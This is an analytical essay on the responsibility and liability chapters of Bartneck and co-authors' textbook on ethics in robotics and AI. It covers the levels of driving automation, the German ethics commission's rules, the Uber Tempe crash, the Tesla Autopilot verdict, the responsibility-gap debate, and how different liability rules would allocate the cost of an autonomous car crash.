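# Responsibility, liability and self-driving cars in the ethics textbook by Christoph Bartneck and co-authors

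## What do the two chapters cover, and who wrote them?

*An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021), by Christoph Bartneck, Christoph Lütge, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh, is a 117-page textbook that is free to download. It is written for students, policy makers and professionals, and its twelve chapters cover subjects from fairness and privacy to sex robots and weapons. Chapter 5 covers responsibility and liability for damage done by robots and AI systems. Chapter 10 covers autonomous vehicles (AVs), the book's term for self-driving cars, meaning vehicles that can drive for a sustained period without a human operator. The authors keep the word "autonomous" because it is established, but they grant that in philosophy autonomy means giving oneself one's own rules, which no car does.

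### A book written in five days

Bartneck, Lütge and their two co-authors wrote the book at the National University of Singapore between 2 and 6 February 2019, in what its organisers call a book sprint, where a group meets in one place and writes a whole book in a few days with the help of a facilitator. A European Union project on research ties with Australia, Singapore and New Zealand made the meeting possible. The German edition, *Ethik in KI und Robotik*, came out first, in 2019. Springer's catalogue dates the English e-book to 11 August 2020, although the copyright line says 2021, so the text describes the technology as it stood before either date, in 2019.

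Bartneck has a background in industrial design and human–computer interaction and studies how people come to treat robots as if they were human. He is now a professor of computer science and software engineering at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, according to his page *Ethics in Robotics And AI*. Lütge holds a chair of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich. Wagner teaches aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University and works on trust and deception between robots and people. Welsh was a software engineer in telecommunications before he took a doctorate in philosophy at Canterbury. None of the four biographies mentions legal training, which is relevant to a chapter on liability.

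No chapter carries an individual author's name, and the preface describes the book as a synthesis of the four authors' knowledge. It would therefore be wrong to credit a claim in chapter 5 or chapter 10 to Bartneck alone. The passages on German rules cite an article by Lütge, so he may have helped write them.

Bartneck also discusses self-driving cars in the second edition of another textbook, *Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), written with Belpaeme and four others. It covers liability less fully than the 2021 book, which places liability with the manufacturer or the software company when the system is driving. The 2024 book reports only that manufacturers, insurers, governments and drivers were still negotiating who bears the risk and the responsibility. A few pages later, the authors ask who is responsible if the autonomous part of a remotely operated robot fails, but they don't answer.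 Their discussion of ethics covers care robots, emotional attachment, persuasion, jobs and bias, but not liability. They do call for independent and reliable reporting on the safety of autonomous vehicles, like that in aviation, and doubt that people can consent to the use of these vehicles without it.

### The contents of the two chapters

Chapter 5 is six pages long and opens with two imagined cases. In one, a car crashes while driving itself. In the other, a military drone kills a civilian because its software mistakes her for an enemy general. Bartneck and his co-authors use the cases to separate moral responsibility from liability. Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for an outcome, whatever a court decides. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and it may lead to compensation or punishment. They then cover product liability, which is a producer's liability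 for harm that its product causes and which normally requires a defect, and strict liability, which is a duty to compensate for harm even without fault. In their example, a cat's owner pays for damage the cat does to someone else's property, despite having done nothing wrong. The chapter ends with the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed to a harm, and with a few lines on fines against companies.

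Chapter 10 is longer and more loosely organized. It sorts AVs into levels, describes the market, argues that AVs could prevent most crashes, and recounts several early crashes of Tesla cars and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car. It then covers the German ethical guidelines and eight open questions. Liability gets one paragraph. The longest discussion is about crashes that a car can no longer avoid, which writers usually approach through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose between two harms, such as one death or several. The remaining questions include privacy, security, the design of the controls, the driver's power to overrule the system, and whether AVs might one day become compulsory.

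### Six levels of automation

In both chapters, responsibility depends on who or what was driving, so Bartneck and colleagues use a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. The US Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) each have a version, and the authors find that the two differ only in details.

| Level | Name in the textbook | What the vehicle does | What remains for the driver |
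|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing by itself | All of the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | One function, such as braking for an obstacle | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Brakes, accelerates and changes lanes | Watching at all times, ready to take over |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives itself under certain circumstances | Taking over when the system hands back control, after some seconds' notice |
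| 4 | High driving automation | Drives itself under standard circumstances | Nothing, unless conditions such as bad weather fall outside the standard |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives itself in all circumstances | Nothing |

Chapter 5 calls the step from level 2 to level 3 the crucial leap. A level 2 car may steer and brake, but its driver has to supervise it constantly, so after a crash there is always a person who ought to have been watching. At level 3 that duty lapses for a while. The car must then handle a broad range of situations alone, including critical ones, at least until the driver has had time to take over again. Manufacturers often allow ten seconds for this. If the car crashes before then, the driver was not in control and had no duty to be. The rest of chapter 5 addresses who is responsible in such cases.

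The two chapters word level 3 slightly differently. According to chapter 5, the driver need not monitor the car "at any time"; according to chapter 10, the driver need not monitor it "at all times". Read literally, chapter 5 would let the driver stop paying attention altogether. Chapter 10's wording is better because it leaves room for a duty to notice a request to take over, and a ten-second handover is pointless if nobody is there to respond. After discussing the Tesla crashes in chapter 10, the authors say that drivers should not play games or read email behind the wheel. That is clearly right for level 2, where they place every Tesla, but they do not say whether it also applies at level 3, where the driver need not watch the road.

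German names for the levels of automation are also offset by one from the English names, so the level numbers are safer to use when comparing texts in the two languages. German officials call level 4 *Vollautomatisierung*, literally "full automation", while in the textbook "full driving automation" means level 5.

The authors reported that, as of 2019, no AV beyond level 2 or level 3 was available to buy. Audi had claimed in 2018 that its A8 was the first car capable of level 3. Vehicles above that level ran only in trials or as buses in controlled environments. Singapore had completed a test of autonomous taxis in 2018, Japan was planning to introduce them on a large scale for the Tokyo Olympics, and the AV company Waymo was collecting data so that it could enter the market later.

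Bartneck and colleagues wrote in their 2024 textbook that fully autonomous vehicles (AVs) were still not widely available. They classed most AVs of the time as level 3, but cited a 2020 safety report in which Waymo claimed level 4 for its own vehicles, including the ability to stop safely when the system fails. This claim matters for liability because a level 4 car that can stop safely by itself does not depend on an alert driver. Driver inattention, which is central to the crashes in chapter 10, would then no longer be a factor.

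### The German ethics commission

For rules, the textbook relies most on the BMVI Ethics Commission's report *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). BMVI is the German abbreviation for Germany's transport ministry. The minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the commission in 2016 to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". He and the commission's chair, Udo Di Fabio, presented the report in Berlin on 20 June 2017 (acatech, *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines*, 2017). Dobrindt was keen to promote it as the world's first set of ethical guidelines for automated driving, according to TUM's interview with Lütge, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

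Di Fabio is a law professor at Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other thirteen members were a mixed group:

- professors of law, philosophy, business ethics and technology assessment, Lütge among them
- a member of Daimler's board of management, Renata Jungo Brüngger, and Volkswagen's head of research and development, Ulrich Eichhorn
- the heads of the country's largest consumer federation, of the automobile club ADAC and of acatech, the national academy of engineering
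- the founding president of a Bavarian centre for digitalisation, a retired federal prosecutor and a Catholic auxiliary bishop.

The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and finished in about nine months. Its five working groups covered unavoidable harm, data, human-machine interaction, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times at the ministry. In January 2017 it heard outside experts, including philosophers, a data protection official and a managing director of the car industry's association. On another day, the members rode in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers.

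The members produced 20 rules, followed by a longer discussion of points they had argued over and partly left open. The second rule sets the basic condition that the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Other rules call for a record of who was in control at each moment, systems that almost never need to hand control abruptly to the driver in an emergency, and lessons on automated driving in driving schools. The rules also shift liability from the motorist towards manufacturers and operators. This was a change for Germany, where the driver or the keeper ultimately bore the risk of a crash. The keeper is the person or company that runs a vehicle for its own use and bears the costs, and is often the owner. In unavoidable crashes, the rules forbid choosing between people by age, sex or physical condition.

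In *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance*, the law firm Bird & Bird described the rules as non-binding recommendations to industry that German courts might still consult in liability cases. The firm also noted that an amended Road Traffic Act, with provisions on automated driving, took effect the day after the report appeared. In a plan sent to parliament in August 2017, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) welcomed the report and promised to work towards a legal framework that would make the principles for unavoidable crashes binding on those who program driving computers.

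Chapters 5 and 10 both cite the German ethics code as an authority, on liability and dilemmas respectively, and Lütge, one of the textbook's four authors, helped to write it. Agreement between the book and the code therefore doesn't independently confirm either. Lütge's biography in the first chapter discloses his role, but chapter 10 describes the commission and its members without mentioning that he was one of them, and it cites his own article, *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), as further reading. The presence of Daimler and Volkswagen on the commission is less clearly a problem than it may look, since the commission moved accountability towards manufacturers, including those two firms.

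The two texts also match less closely than the citations suggest. The BMVI Ethics Commission concentrated on levels 4 and 5, where the car does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. The crash in chapter 5 is part of a discussion of level 3, where the human and the system take turns driving. The commission said outright that the manufacturer and the operator are accountable for driverless vehicles. For lower levels of automation, it described problems in dividing accountability and asked for controls that make clear at any moment who is driving.

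### Reception

At least one American university lists the book by Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues among its open teaching materials. Philip Højme, an ethicist at the University of Warsaw, published a full review in April 2026, titled *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI (Five Years Later)*. Højme (2026) recommends the book to lay readers, students and scholars who want a concise introduction. His sharpest criticism is of a remark in chapter 9, unrelated to cars, that robotic replacement parts raise no ethical dilemma so long as they only restore a lost function.

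Højme lists Chapter 10 among the parts that need revision because of fleet learning, in which software learns from the combined experience of many vehicles. Højme argues that carmakers used to treat machine learning as one part of their safety measures but now treat it as central to the safety of self-driving vehicles, and that a new edition should explain this change.

The request is fair, though the chapter treats the matter too briefly rather than wrongly. The authors already say in one paragraph that AVs learn offline, usually as a whole fleet, and that a car which learned by itself on the road might become erratic. In 2017 the German commission similarly accepted systems that manufacturers train during development, but wanted to keep those that continue learning in traffic away from safety-critical functions. Højme does not ask for changes to chapter 5, but the same development is relevant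 to it. The authors observe there that even programmers often cannot tell how a system arrived at its result. If much of a car's safety now depends on learned software, that difficulty will come up in more crashes than it did in 2019.

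## Who is to blame when an autonomous system causes harm?

In the level 3 crash that opens chapter 5, the driver had no duty to be in control, and the software did what its programmers wrote it to do. The company is left as the candidate for blame, but Bartneck and colleagues ask what happens if it did everything possible to prevent an accident and one happened anyway. They don't answer straight away. They turn next to the drone case, which they discuss at much greater length and which contains most of their reasoning about blame.

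### The drone and the general's twin

Two countries, Red and Blue, are at war. General Samantha Jones commands the Red air force. Her identical twin, Jennifer, is a hairdresser who has no part in the war. Blue has images of Samantha's face and does not know that Jennifer exists. An autonomous Blue drone with face recognition software mistakes Jennifer for the general as she takes her daughter to kindergarten. Just after she drops the child off, the drone fires a missile at her car and kills her. Killing the general would have been lawful, but killing Jennifer violates international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, which protects civilians who take no active part in the war effort.

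The authors then retell the story with human pilots who fly the drone remotely. The pilots get clear images of Jennifer, run several of them through the same software and compare her with their own photographs of Samantha. Every check indicates that she is the general, because the database holds only high-value targets, not the whole enemy population. The pilots have orders to find and destroy the general, so they fire.

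Bartneck and colleagues find the two versions "very similar". The drone fired for the same reason as the pilots, a match in a database, and in both versions the fault was that the database didn't include Jennifer's face. If it had, the software might have reported that the woman could be either sister, and a person would then have had to decide what to do. They concede "one or two differences" without naming them. One that seems important is that a court can question the pilots, who could explain why they trusted the match and whether it struck them as odd that an enemy commander was dropping a child off at kindergarten. The comparison therefore works better for the cause of the death than for what happens afterwards.

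### From the causal chain to the state that pays

Bartneck and co-authors argue that before blaming anyone, one must establish the chain of events that led to the wrong and find out who or what made the decisions. In Jennifer's case, the chain includes the political leader who declared war, the pilots or the programmers, and the intelligence officers who missed the twin. The authors call all of these contributing factors, but being part of the chain does not yet make anyone guilty.

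They next separate moral responsibility from liability. Liability requires evidence and a legal proceeding. At a court martial, the prosecution would have to prove its facts beyond reasonable doubt, and the pilots would reply that they had a reasonable expectation that the software was accurate. The authors think a conviction unlikely, since the pilots intended to kill an enemy general, which is a lawful act in war. Moral responsibility does not wait for a verdict. General Jones would be furious, and would naturally hold the pilots responsible, or the officer who ordered the mission, or the politicians. (The text has her blaming the leaders of the Red State, her own side, which is probably a slip for Blue.)

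Her anger shows that people blame each other whatever a court decides, but it does not show when that blame is justified. Her blame might be unfair to the pilots for the same reasons that would lead a court to acquit them. The chapter describes a standard of proof for legal responsibility but offers no comparable test for moral responsibility.

A court can punish a pilot, but Bartneck and his co-authors ask what it would mean to punish an autonomous weapon that "cannot feel or suffer", and how it could be responsible at all when it only follows its program and its data. They propose an openly pragmatic remedy, which is to use strict liability to assign responsibility for the weapon's actions to a human or to the state that operates it.

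The problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm, leads to the same conclusion. In the textbook's military example, the general ordered the mission, the pilots confirmed the target on faulty intelligence, and the software's designers will blame whoever supplied the data. Bartneck and his co-authors say that courts often find nobody at fault in complex cases, and that the law normally assigns blame to a collective entity, here the Blue State. For civilian AI, that entity is the company, since programmers have to work within its strategy. The textbook cites fines of around €25 billion against Volkswagen in 2016 and around $16 billion against Bank of America in 2014 as evidence that such sanctions can be substantial.

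Strict liability settles who pays, but Bartneck and co-authors write as though it also settled who is to blame. Compensation from Blue would help Jennifer's daughter and give Blue a reason to improve its database. But Blue would owe the money even if everyone involved had taken all possible care, so the payment would not be evidence that anyone acted badly. The two corporate examples obscure this because neither is a case of harm without fault. Volkswagen had rigged diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and Bank of America was settling claims that it and firms it had bought misled investors about mortgage securities.

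An organization can itself deserve blame. If Blue sent out a drone that could recognize only targets, with no procedure for catching lookalikes, its air force was careless even if each officer followed orders. But someone has to examine Blue's conduct to conclude that, and strict liability lets a court award compensation without doing so.

### The responsibility gap

Chapter 5 does not mention the debate about whether anyone can deserve blame in such cases, although philosophers had been having it for fifteen years when the textbook was written. *The responsibility gap*, published by Matthias in 2004, gave the debate its usual name and provides a test for responsibility, which the chapter lacks. Matthias holds that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have alternatives to choose from. This test gives clear answers for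 ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she is in control and is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as specified. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn while in use do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that uses stored images of the terrain it has crossed to judge what lies ahead, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars. The makers of a neural network cannot simply read what it has learned and can only test it. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control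 over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He considers it unrealistic to give the machines up, and notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Matthias's argument fits cars less well than Mars vehicles. A car's software learns offline, so the manufacturer can test each version and decide not to release it, whereas the Mars programmer had no such control. A company that knows its car's error rate and sells it anyway does so knowingly and with alternatives, even though the software remains opaque and, as Matthias would add, good statistics don't rule out a particular error. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a maker of learning elevators might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers.

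Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the system has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
- The commanding officer did not choose the target, so punishing her for the choice would be unfair.
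- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that would make them feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent.

A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers with machines. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't control them but are too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

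Sparrow's point about suffering is a fuller version of the textbook's question about punishment. Jennifer's death differs from his case because the Blue drone made a targeting error while following its rules, and Sparrow stipulates that his aircraft made no such error. He accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon, such as artillery shells that may land off target, takes on the risk. By that standard, there is no responsibility gap in Jennifer's case, and the Blue general who ordered the mission is the first person to question. Sparrow does support the textbook's comparison in one respect, since he points out that leaving the decision to fire with a human does not remove the difficulty if the human relies on an AI system to identify the target.

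Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that there is a gap even for Sparrow's more independent robots. Sparrow compares these robots to child soldiers, and Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. When Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and nearby countries, they argue, Kony and the adults who helped him were clearly responsible for the killings. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it. An army that deploys a robot that is almost good enough has no more excuse than an adult who lets a learner drive alone because the learner can almost drive.

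This reply is convincing where the people in charge knew, or should have known, that the system was inadequate. It is weaker when a good system fails, and Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains in such cases. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, called its tolerance level. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge that meets this level, nobody is at fault, because building a stronger one would have wasted resources. Simpson and Müller also discuss a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company that sells the drug is responsible for this harm because it knows the drug can cause it, but it is not blameworthy if the side effects stay within the accepted rate.

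Simpson and Müller offer an answer to the question that chapter 5 left open. A carmaker that did everything it should have done may still be responsible for a crash, meaning it must answer for it and perhaps pay, without deserving blame. The difficulty then lies in deciding how reliable the car had to be, which they assign to public authorities, and in finding out whether the company met that standard.

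### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator behind the wheel. The textbook calls this "an accident which probably no human driver could have avoided". In the next sentence, it adds that the car's emergency braking had been turned off to avoid false alarms and that the operator was not acting appropriately. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if no human could have avoided the crash, the operator's conduct made no difference to it.

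The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reached a different conclusion. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The board adopted the report in November 2019, nine months after the book sprint but about nine months before the English e-book appeared, so the authors could still have corrected the sentence.

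The software had much longer to react than the operator, who had one second. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and tracked her the whole time, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could no longer prevent it. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the force of a crash and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

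The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to stop paying attention). It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

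Many people contributed here too, and the investigators easily found some who had acted badly, but dividing the blame is hard. The operator's distraction does not excuse Uber, because the board called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had made her attention the last safeguard. In Simpson and Müller's terms, Uber let a learner drive and then failed to supervise the person who was supposed to oversee it.

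The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the crash, the Yavapai County Attorney, found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, and the company never faced charges. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Bartneck and his co-authors expect in Chapter 5 that sanctions will often fall on companies rather than individuals. In Tempe, only the operator received a criminal sanction, although Uber had settled privately with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

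### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

Chapter 10 criticizes Tesla more pointedly. It calls the name "Autopilot" ethically questionable because it gives the wrong idea of a level 2 system, in which drivers must keep their attention and hands on the task. The authors argue that telling drivers they are responsible is not enough, and that companies must set out drivers' duties very clearly. They recall the 1970s scandal over whether Nestlé had given mothers adequate rules for using its baby milk. On this view, a manufacturer can be partly to blame for a crash even when the driver plainly is too.

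A Florida jury accepted a version of that view in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. He hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had often blamed the driver in such cases, and this defence succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* points out that in *Benavides* the victims were, for the first time, bystanders. They had never agreed to Tesla's terms or had a chance to read its warnings.

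Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, so the jurors did not rule on the name Autopilot itself. They considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer still told them that choosing the name showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Other evidence bears more directly on the textbook's point. McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom let the warning claim go to trial partly because a driver might find it hard to work out the risks from the manual on the car's touchscreen. On the design claim, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, monitored the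 driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled a separate suit with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

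In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the accident, and that the plaintiffs' experts had only speculated that other features or warnings would have changed his behaviour. The last point is the strongest. McGee's admission proves that he was a cause of the crash, but not whether a camera that noticed his inattention, or a system that refused to work on that road, would also have prevented it.

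The $42.6 million in the award compensates the victims for Tesla's share of the harm, and Tesla can owe it under product liability without deserving punishment. Florida law allows punitive damages only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", in the words of a ruling that Tesla quotes. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because Tesla could be less to blame than McGee and still seriously to blame. Tesla's better argument is that a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, on what the company calls a materially identical record.

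Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. In July, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. If the judges strike out only the punitive damages, Tesla will still have to pay for a third of the harm, but the finding that it deserved punishment will no longer stand.

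## Who should pay for the damage?

The jurors in the Tesla trial divided the damages according to fault. Bartneck and colleagues would settle many such payments without establishing fault. In chapter 5, *Responsibility and Liability in the Case of AI Systems*, they propose strict liability for harm that nobody intended and perhaps nobody could foresee. They report that liability for cars that were driving themselves is already moving from the driver or owner to companies, and in chapter 10 they predict that it will become a matter of product liability. Recorders like those in aircraft would show who was in control, and companies would often face the sanctions.

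However, "strict liability" covers several rules. A keeper or a producer can owe money without being at fault, and a public fund can pay without anyone being liable. The textbook gives examples of all three.

### A cat, a product and a vaccine

When a cat causes damage, its owner pays rather than its breeder, because the owner keeps the animal. The same reasoning would make a car's keeper pay, which is the arrangement that Bartneck and his co-authors say is disappearing.

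Under product liability, the producer pays instead. Lawyers often call it strict because victims need not prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the product was defective, unlike the neighbour whose vase the cat broke, who has no defect to prove.

The third example is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Bartneck and colleagues place "within the framework of strict liability". Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and families must generally claim from the program before suing a manufacturer. The program protects producers from liability, so it is a poor model for making carmakers liable.

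### One crash under four rules

Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself on a German motorway, brakes too late and injures a passenger in the car ahead. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to €100,000. The driver was looking away, as the law permits, and the system never signalled him to take over. The manufacturer can document that it designed and tested the car carefully, and nobody can prove that anyone was at fault.

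| Rule | What the passenger must prove | Who pays the €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | That someone failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure injured her | Nobody, so she or her own insurers bear the loss |
| Keeper liability | That the car injured her while in operation | The keeper, in practice through the motor insurer |
| Product liability | That the car had a defect, and that the defect injured her | The manufacturer if she succeeds, otherwise nobody |
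| No-fault fund | That she has an injury of the kind the fund covers | The fund, and through it whoever finances it |

German law makes negligence claims easier by presuming that the driver was at fault unless he proves otherwise, but here the car's records would show that he was not. According to the German parliament's research service, however, only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a technical fault or an error by the automation generally does not count as force majeure (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026, *Autonomes Fahren*). The passenger can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

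Product liability gives the least certain result, which is awkward for a textbook that relies on it. A flaw in the braking software can be a defect even if the developers were careful, but a crash alone does not prove a flaw. Even a car that is much safer than a human driver will sometimes crash, and its manufacturer can argue that the car was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. EU law also excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, though a company that knows its learned software makes occasional unpredictable errors might struggle to use this defence. Bartneck and co-authors recommend strict liability especially for harm that nobody could foresee, but a product liability claim is most likely to fail in those cases.

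New Zealand, where Bartneck teaches, has run a no-fault fund for accidental injuries since 1974. Levies on petrol and vehicle licences help finance its payments for road injuries. In return for this cover, victims cannot sue for compensation. The fund replaces 80% of lost earnings and pays nothing for pain itself, so the passenger would probably receive less than €100,000. A flat levy would give carmakers little reason to improve their software.

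Keeper liability is the best of the four for the passenger. Product liability puts the cost on the company that can correct the fault. A legal system can have both advantages by letting the keeper's insurer pay first and then recover the money from the manufacturer.

### The commission's rules and the airbag

The textbook cites the German ethics code for the transfer of liability to companies, but rule 10 of that code, which the BMVI Ethics Commission proposed, names the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law as well as manufacturers and operators. Bartneck and colleagues leave out these public bodies, which would matter if, say, a car crashed because a public traffic centre sent it false information about a closed lane.

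The commission listed ten groups of potentially responsible parties, which still included drivers and keepers but also garages, component suppliers and the operators of communications networks. It made manufacturers responsible for the quality of the safety data they use, even when they buy it from others, but suggested that network operators could be responsible for transmitting it reliably. The commission therefore wanted more parties to share liability, whereas the textbook describes liability passing from one party to another.

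Rule 11 applies the ordinary principles of product liability to damage from an activated driving system. The commission inferred that manufacturers and operators must keep improving their systems, monitor those already delivered, and upgrade them where possible and reasonable. This addition is useful because a company can change a car's software long after selling the car.

Section 1.6 of the commission's report is harder to reconcile with the textbook. The commission held that it is always wrong for an automated vehicle to kill someone, but asked whether the manufacturer is liable. It compared collision avoidance systems to airbags. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk.

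The airbag principle is close to a negligence standard. Under it, the blameless company in chapter 5's level 3 crash owes nothing, while strict liability could make it pay. Bartneck and colleagues cite the code to support their position but don't mention this conflict.

The two positions are closer on design flaws. Courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is nearly the same as asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. The positions differ more over manufacturing flaws, such as an airbag that leaves the factory with a broken sensor. That airbag is defective however good the quality control was, and the commission's sentence, read literally, would wrongly excuse its maker.

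### Recorders, handovers and overruling

Rule 16 of the BMVI Ethics Commission requires a clear distinction between driverless systems and cars whose driver can overrule the system and therefore stays accountable. The rule emphasizes the moment when a person hands control to the system, and it is the basis for the commission's demands for clear controls and a record of who was driving. The commission wanted an international standard for these records because cars cross borders.

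Much of this is now law for level 3. In Germany, the car must record its position, when and for how long the system was driving, and any request for the driver to take over, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. A UN regulation allows level 3 lane keeping systems to operate only while their "black box" is working, according to Mondaq's *UN regulation on level 3 lane keeping system*.

The details of the log can decide a case. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over and crashes two seconds later. The driver might be blamed if the log records only who was nominally in control, but the time of the request would show that he had almost no chance to react. The commission wanted drivers to have an adequate transition period. If an emergency leaves no time for one, the vehicle should keep control and bring itself to a safe condition.

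However, a log of who was in control does not show why the software braked late. An investigator needs sensor and software data for that, and the manufacturer often holds them. The textbook's comparison with flight recorders does not account for this difference, since an independent authority normally examines a flight recorder after a crash. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that in Germany it is still unclear what data insurers may see, partly because of data protection law, and that this uncertainty can delay claims.

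Bartneck and colleagues leave open whether the driver of a level 4 or level 5 car should be able to overrule it. Engineers often oppose this because it makes the system more vulnerable. Waymo argued that its car would have avoided a collision with a motorcyclist in 2018 if the driver had not taken back control. But people may not accept a car that they cannot overrule, so Bartneck and colleagues suggest that it might be better to let drivers overrule the car for now and reconsider later. The commission, which discussed the question for cars that share the driving with a person, supported this on the principle that free people may make unreasonable choices and that there is "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom".

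Both arguments leave out the people outside the car, who did not choose the risk. Letting a driver intervene also affects liability, although chapter 10 does not discuss this, because the driver may then have to answer for intervening badly or for failing to intervene. German law offers a sensible compromise. The driver of a level 3 car can override the system or switch it off at any time. In a level 4 car, the passengers can switch off the automated driving, but the car then stops itself in as safe a place as possible. They can end the journey without steering, which avoids the kind of error that Waymo blamed for its collision.

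### Did the Vienna Convention make the shift possible?

Bartneck and colleagues write that a 2014 update to the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) made it possible to move liability to manufacturers. They also read the original treaty as making the driver responsible for the car. The treaty does not support either statement as a claim about liability. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, but it does not determine who pays after a crash. Article 3 leaves states free to apply their own rules on third-party insurance to foreign vehicles.

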